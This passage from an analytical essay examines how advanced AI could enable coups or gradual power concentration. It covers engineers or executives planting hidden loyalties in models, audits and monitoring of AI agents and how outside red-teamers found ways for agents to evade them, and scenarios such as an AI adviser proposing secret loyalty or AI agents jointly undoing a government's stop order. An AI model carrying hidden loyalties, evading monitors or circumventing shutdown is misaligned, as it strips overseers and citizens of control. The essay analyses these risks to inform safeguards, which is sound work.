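The gradual path seems more plausible than the drone army. Most of its steps would be profitable even for a company with no political aims, and an executive who would never order an attack on the government might happily accept a seat on a council. But the gradual path requires a government that lets very few companies supply nearly everything.

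### Why arms makers are a poor precedent

Companies have sold weapons to governments for centuries without using them to take over their own countries. But Davidson told Filan that AI could remove the obstacles that have stopped them. Autonomous weapons don't need soldiers to operate them, and there may be only one to three companies with the most capable AI, rather than many suppliers who would have to collude. In the extreme case, a single project's AI systems would design all of an army's equipment.

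Arms makers are also easier for governments to control because they often have few other large customers. A company that sells AI to millions of businesses can survive losing a defence contract.

The comparison with arms makers still holds in one respect. A manufacturer has little control over a tank after delivering it, and Anthropic apparently had no more control over the Pentagon's copy of Claude. An AI company that sold such a system without a hidden loyalty would be in much the same position. The lack of coups by arms makers is therefore a little reassuring about honest AI suppliers, but we can learn hardly anything from it about dishonest ones.

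### Researchers, engineers and security staff

Technical staff can work directly on the systems but have little authority over what the company does with them. A chief executive may have that authority but lack the technical skill, and so would need staff or AI systems to do the work.

An engineer who wanted a model to serve some private purpose would have to act covertly and, like a colonel plotting a coup, would have no lawful intermediate step to take. The chief executive can call an unusual request a business decision, but an engineer has to explain it to a manager. A colleague who noticed something wrong could also report it, and the company could then cut off the engineer's access within minutes.

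An engineer at an AI company might not have to hurry the way a colonel plotting a coup does. The colonel eventually has to tell soldiers what to do, and any of them might talk. An engineer who had secretly changed a model could tell nobody and wait. Technical staff, though outsiders, may therefore rely more on secrecy than on speed.

Waiting is also risky, because companies replace their models often and engineers change jobs. A changed model gives nobody power over a state until an important institution relies on it, and an engineer can't arrange that because other people decide where the model is used. An insider therefore seems more dangerous when helping someone with more authority, such as an executive or an official. Forethought also mentions that foreign adversaries might want a model to have a hidden loyalty.

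Filan wondered whether the people who lead work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, would be best placed to carry out a plot to take power. Davidson thought the people who shape a model's personality and goals late in its training would be better placed. He added that a plot would ideally also include the people who test the model, and gave this as a reason to keep testers separate from those who do the late training.

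Staff can also check their leaders by refusing to do something, resigning together or telling the public. A company that depends on its staff can't ignore this, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023. Forethought recommends legal protection and secure channels for whistleblowers. It also wants employees to keep some influence over AI development even after AI could replace them. A company under commercial pressure would have little reason to agree to that unless a law or contract required it.

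### Do the safeguards bind the people at the top?

Most safeguards inside a company work better against an engineer than against the person who runs it. The table gives a rough judgement of the main ones.

| Safeguard | Against one engineer | Against the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of models and their training data | Strong, if auditors see enough | Weaker, if the chief executive decides what they see |
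| Separate teams for training and testing | Strong, as one person can't easily control both | Weaker, as both teams have the same boss |
| Logs of who uses which model, and for what | Strong, if somebody reads them | Weak, if the chief executive is exempt |
| Approval by several people for access to unrestricted models | Strong | Depends on whether those people fear dismissal |
| Outside assessors | Limited, as they can't watch everyone | Useful, if they can publish what they find |

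Forethought argues that security at AI companies has to hold even against senior executives. This is an unusual demand, because security staff normally work for those executives. One partial solution is to make tampering visible to people the chief executive can't dismiss. For example, a company can record a digital fingerprint of a finished model and store it in several safe places, so that others can later check whether anyone has changed the model.

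Audits depend heavily on access. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that testing small models from the outside rarely detected a planted loyalty, even when the testers knew whom it served, and that checking the training data worked better. Forethought wants auditors to see a model's internals, its training data and ideally the code behind it, but companies regard much of this as trade secrets. If they refuse, Forethought would next prefer to give an internal team full access and outsiders less. That would catch a rogue engineer, but the team may be unwilling to accuse its own chief executive.

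When a company separates duties, different teams control different stages of development, so plotters need people in every team. Forethought thinks companies should keep duties split between human teams even after AI could do all the work. A chief executive can still reorganise the teams or choose who leads them, as a patient president can choose loyal officers, but reorganising takes time and employees would notice.

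Logs are useful only if they cover the right activity and somebody acts on them. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. The company also acknowledged that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. As far as anyone knows, no executive was trying to hide anything, and logging would presumably work less well if one were.

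*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes written rules on who may use a company's internal models and for what purpose, with a technical team to monitor their use and a separate board to oversee decisions. It also recommends telling selected government agencies what the internal models can do. This would make it harder for company leaders to hide a capability, but a president would also learn which company to pressure.

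In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside assessors internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would get access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

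OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company agreed with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on the scope of each organization's work. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Outside assessors can find problems that a company has missed. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes three weeks of testing by two outside researchers, who found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring an important type of training when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to that training for its most capable models.

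That was a test of how well OpenAI watches its AI agents. Finding out whether a chief executive has private, unmonitored access to the strongest model would be a separate task, and an assessor's agreed scope might not include it. The comparison with banks also overstates the assessors' authority, because US bank examiners work for public agencies with legal powers, while these assessors were invited by the companies. A company could presumably end the arrangement, though doing so suddenly would alarm its staff, its customers and the government.

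The limits on publication matter most for exclusive access, because what an unreleased model can do and who can use it are among the facts a company is most likely to call confidential. Even a short delay could matter. If a company's lead lasts three months and its assessors wait three months to publish, the public will learn about the lead when it is over.

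## Does AI weaken the link between position and speed?

Advanced AI could let outsiders prepare more gradually and incumbents seize power more quickly. Either change would make it harder to guess someone's strategy from their position. Most of this depends on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated, such as robots that can replace an army's soldiers. Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that the dangers it described required AI far more advanced than anything available then. Models have improved a lot since then, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into a real company's servers, but no army has replaced its soldiers with machines.

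### A plot with two people instead of ten

Plotters hurry mainly because somebody may talk. In the earlier example, ten people who each had a 1 percent chance per month of giving a plot away had a 30 percent chance of keeping it secret for a year. If AI systems did the work of eight of them, the other two would have a 79 percent chance (0.99²⁴). Their chance would also stay above half for almost three years, rather than seven months. An outsider with those odds could prepare slowly.

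It is doubtful whether AI can replace the other eight. Current systems can help with planning and write software, but coup plotters mostly recruit colleagues for what they command, such as a battalion or the guards at an airport. Only autonomous weapons or hacking on a very large scale could substitute for those forces. A colonel with today's AI would still need other officers, and would still have to tell the soldiers something on the day of the coup.

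AI also helps the people who look for plots. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of how AI supports authoritarian rule, reports that AI has dramatically cut the cost and labour of watching a population. It gives no figure for plotters in particular. As an illustration, if better surveillance raised each plotter's monthly risk of exposure from 1 to 5 percent, two plotters would have only a 29 percent chance of keeping their secret for a year (0.95²⁴), which would cancel out the advantage of needing fewer accomplices.

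Governments control most of this surveillance, so it helps incumbents more than outsiders.

### AI systems as witnesses

The AI systems could also expose the plot. The company that runs them may keep logs, and the model may refuse to help. Forethought recommends setting up AI systems to alert several independent people if someone asks for help with a coup, which it calls "AI whistleblowing".

If each of eight accomplices has a 1 percent chance of leaking the plot in a given month, replacing them with AI systems removes a monthly leak risk of about 7.7 percent (1 − 0.99⁸). If the AI systems are more likely than that to expose the plot in a given month, the plotters would be safer with the eight people. AI systems do their work through many small requests, and each one could lead to discovery. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 per request, about 80 requests a month would carry the same risk as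 the eight accomplices, and a team of AI agents can make that many in minutes.

On the other hand, copies of one model tend to behave alike. Suppose a plotter invites eight officers to join, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of reporting the plot. The chance that none of them reports it is about 17 percent (0.8⁸). If the plotter instead relies on eight copies of a model that all act the same way, and there is a 20 percent chance that the model reports such plots, the chance that none of them reports it is 80 percent. However, if the model reliably refuses to take part, every copy will refuse.

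Training a model to refuse to help with a coup is difficult, because it may not recognise one from a single conversation. Some preparation is legal, such as lobbying, and people repairing security holes have to look for them just as attackers do. Forethought therefore wants companies to log how people use their models and later review the logs for suspicious patterns, taking each user's job into account.

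A review like this would work best against slow plots, because they leave months of records. It would be least effective when a plot succeeds before anyone reads the logs, so good logging would give outsiders a new reason to act quickly.

Forethought offers these measures as recommendations and reports no test of how well they would work against a plot.

Some plotters could avoid the logs by running an open model on their own computers. A chief executive or a president might also get an exemption from monitoring, which an engineer or a colonel probably couldn't. How long someone can safely spend preparing may therefore still depend on their position.

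### The other reasons for haste

Outsiders also hurry because they have no lawful intermediate steps, but AI changes this for some of them. The US law on seditious conspiracy, which carries the 20-year sentence, applies to two or more people, so someone who plotted only with AI systems probably wouldn't break it, though they might break other laws. The change is bigger for companies, which can lawfully spend years building robots and factories that could later be useful in a coup, whereas an officer has nothing similar to build openly.

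Nobody can take a presidency in parts, and AI does less to change that. An outsider with a robot army would still have to remove the president in one move. The exception would be a state where machines carry out most orders and someone other than the president secretly controls those machines. That person could take over one government function after another while the president remained in office and kept signing documents.

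### How incumbents could move faster

AI could shorten the time a government needs for each lawful step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence to AI without a sudden takeover. They expect AI systems to be able to deploy new regulations "almost instantly" because of how fast such systems process information, but they don't give an example of a government that has done it.

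Drafting is only part of the work, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses "asymmetric acceleration" for the problem that people, and institutions with fixed schedules, don't speed up when technology does. One of its examples is the approval of the first Covid vaccine in the United States. A key meeting took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

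Suppose each step in a gradual takeover needs four months of preparation and two months of fixed waiting, for notice periods and parliamentary sittings. Five steps in a row take 30 months. If AI makes the preparation ten times as fast, each step takes 2.4 months and all five take 12 months. Even if preparation took no time, the five steps would take ten months unless the leader also shortened the waiting periods.

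Opponents have fixed schedules too. If a court needs a year to rule on the first step, the slower leader will have completed three of the five steps by then, and the faster one all five. Hungary's government had already filled many senior judges' posts when the EU's court ruled against forcing out the old judges, and a government that used AI could get further ahead.

I still expect AI to matter less than having the votes. Without AI, Bukele's party replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber on the first day it had a majority, and Hitler took 52 days to gain the power to legislate alone. Opponents can also use AI, for instance to read a 400-page bill and prepare a lawsuit overnight.

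Incumbents could take power faster if they no longer needed willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that security forces can refuse particular orders and, if the government treats them or their families badly enough, can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automating these forces would weaken both restraints.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government centralises AI development, and only the president and a few senior officials are allowed to use the most advanced hacking tools. The army replaces many of its soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he uses the tools to hack into a wide range of the army's AI systems at once. He disables some, uses the others to impose martial law, and disbands the legislature.

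The president in this scenario has to hack an army he already commands, presumably because its robots would refuse his order. The scenario is therefore also about how a president might get around a safeguard that works. AI agents have shown that they can break into a company's servers, but taking control of much of a well-defended army all at once is far harder, and the scenario assumes it can be done.

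The invented payoffs used earlier to illustrate Cinar's model can also show how obedient forces might change a leader's choice. When a self-coup had a 70 percent chance of success, the lawful route was better if its chance was above about 33 percent. If obedient machines raised the self-coup's chance to 99 percent, the lawful route would need a chance above about 80 percent to remain the better choice, so more leaders would do better by attempting a self-coup.

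However, obedient machines could also make a leader more patient, because a president whose army can't stage a coup has one less reason to hurry. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the leader faces other urgent threats, such as an impeachment vote or an election that is going badly.

### Slow preparation, then a sudden seizure

Third, someone could prepare for a long time, lawfully or in secret, and then seize power suddenly. This isn't new, since Chávez founded his secret group of officers almost ten years before it acted. But AI could let a plotter build more in that time. A plotter with advanced AI could spend those years getting loyal machines into the army instead of recruiting people who might betray him, as Chávez did.

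Forethought's example begins in 2030, when the US government puts all frontier AI development under one authority, Project Prometheus. The government appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run the project, with very broad powers. Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, and an AI adviser that only he can consult suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.

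Each generation of systems passes the secret loyalty to the next. Outside testers can't find it because the project is so far ahead of everyone else. The military buys drones, tanks and communication networks that serve Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with another country, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Reeves is an outsider, but he has most of what usually lets an incumbent go slowly: a lawful appointment, a good official reason for nearly everything he does early on, and no human accomplice who could inform on him. He moves at the end because he objects to what the president is about to do, which gives him a deadline.

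This story assumes that AI can run research without people, that its loyalties survive every test, and that the army depends on machines. Researchers have planted secret loyalties in small models, but that falls far short of hiding one in a whole army's systems. The story also assumes there is only one project. Forethought argues that if several projects were at a similar level, their systems could monitor each other, and someone outside the leading project would know enough to test its work.

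The other scenario needs less advanced technology. An army has kept its soldiers but relies on AI for strategic advice. Several companies supply such systems, but most personnel use the best one. During a crisis with a foreign power, some senior officers become convinced that the civilian government will do irreparable damage to national security. A few of them are cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools. They break into the advice system and use it to tell everyone in the military at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The officers quickly take the main government buildings, and no unit resists.

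This is a conventional coup. Singh thinks coups are decided by what soldiers believe other soldiers will do, and the plotters here have a better way to create those beliefs. The army had already done the slow part lawfully by coming to depend on one adviser, and the plotters only had to exploit that dependence. AI makes the final step faster here without lengthening the preparation much.

The scenario's weak point is that soldiers can check what the AI system tells them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* mentions the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, where the government could still contest the plotters' claim that they had won. President Erdoğan appeared on television that night through a video call on a presenter's phone. An officer who gets surprising advice from an AI system can telephone another base. The scenario assumes that most officers trust the system enough not to check, or that the plotters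 have cut off other communications.

The table compares these scenarios with the ones from the last two sections. They contain few dates, so most of the preparation times are estimates.

| Scenario | Position | Preparation | Final act | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive coup | Incumbent | Probably years, including elections | Sudden | AI far better than people at persuasion and political strategy |
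| President hacks the army's robots | Incumbent | Probably years, while the army automates | Sudden | A small group can hack many military systems at once |
| Head of a national AI project | Outsider with a government post | Probably years | Sudden | Hidden loyalties that pass every test |
| Officers and the advice system | Outsiders | Perhaps weeks or months | Sudden | Most officers trust one system, and plotters can hack it |
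| Company builds a drone army | Outsider who runs a company | Perhaps a few years of business growth | Sudden | Robots can make weapons without human workers |
| Apex AI | Outsider that gains a share of office | About six years | None | Nobody detects a bias in the government's AI advice |

Five of the six scenarios end in a sudden act, including both that involve an incumbent. This is weak evidence about what would really happen, because Forethought wrote those five for a report on coups. The sixth, Apex, comes from 80,000 Hours' article on power concentration in general.

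The scenarios are more useful for showing what an outsider would need in order to prepare for years. Reeves and the drone company have a lawful organisation as cover and use machines in place of accomplices. The officers have neither the time nor an excuse for long preparation, so they have to act much as plotters always have.

### When nobody is trying to take power

All of this assumes that somebody wants power and chooses a way to get it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody, human or machine, made a coordinated attempt to take it. In their account, states serve their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even dictatorships have had to educate their workers, which they think helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. If AI systems do the work, pay for the state and guard it, the state has less reason to listen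 to its citizens.

Each step towards this could be sensible. A ministry automates to save money, and an army automates because a rival has. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Elections continue but decide less and less. The result resembles executive aggrandizement, except that no executive is directing it.

Davidson replied in rough notes, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, that the convincing versions of this story either depend on AI systems that don't do what people want or end with power in the hands of a few people. He asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies, who are few enough to coordinate, would let themselves lose control if they had truthful AI systems to warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI does what people want is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration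 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Davidson accepts part of the argument. A small elite could end up with nearly all the power without anyone in it having planned this, because it owns the capital and runs the AI systems while competition gradually removes everyone else's influence.

Another critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, and describes one in which AI systems come to run society without people challenging them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that companies would make resistance harder by using their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That seems plausible, but their argument is general, and they don't estimate how strong these pressures would be.

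It also matters whether people could regain their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that formal authority could outlast real influence, but it counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. A government that depends on AI advice but could still replace the system in six months doesn't meet that definition.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, from November 2026, gives a small worked example of how a government could lose authority without anyone plotting to take it. A civilian government orders a military AI system to stop running. Five AI agents manage the computers, and each has an ordinary job, such as deciding which services are essential or restarting essential services that have gone down. None of them can undo the stop order alone, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of one or more agents can restart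 the system, with each agent doing only what its own rules allow.

Different offices approved the four emergency permissions that give the agents these powers. No single permission is dangerous, but two of the six possible pairs are, and each of those pairs combines permissions from different offices. An official who checked only their own office's permission would find nothing wrong.

The example also has a version of the ratchet that helps incumbents, in which records left over from earlier episodes can make the next failure easier. If some agents have already classed the system as essential and made a spare copy of it, the agent that restarts services can undo the stop order on its own.

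The researchers worked all this out by hand for one invented design. They ran no experiment, and their agents follow fixed rules and can't learn or plan. They also claim nothing about politics. They argue that turning a failure like this into authoritarian rule or a coup would still take "a human political project".

The claim about position and speed can't explain the loss of control itself, because it is about people who choose a strategy, and here nobody has one. It could even lead someone who sees power moving slowly and lawfully towards the executive to assume that the president planned it, when several offices had only approved permissions that looked sensible.

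The claim is more useful for what could happen next. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, a sitting government could turn its new capacity against its rivals, or members of the elite could use the confusion to stage a coup. The paper considers the government's route probably more plausible, as one would expect if incumbents have the easier path. Some of the repairs could also help incumbents. A stop order that no AI agent can override protects civilian control, but a president could also use it to shut down systems that other institutions rely on.

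An unplanned gain in power can also become deliberate without any visible change. A president who never planned to weaken parliament may discover that its members can no longer check what the government's AI systems do, and decide to leave it that way. The clearest evidence of intent would probably come when somebody proposed a fix, such as giving a parliamentary committee its own access to the systems. A leader who had gained power by accident would lose little by agreeing, but one who kept finding reasons to delay would be starting to resemble the incumbents in the historical record.
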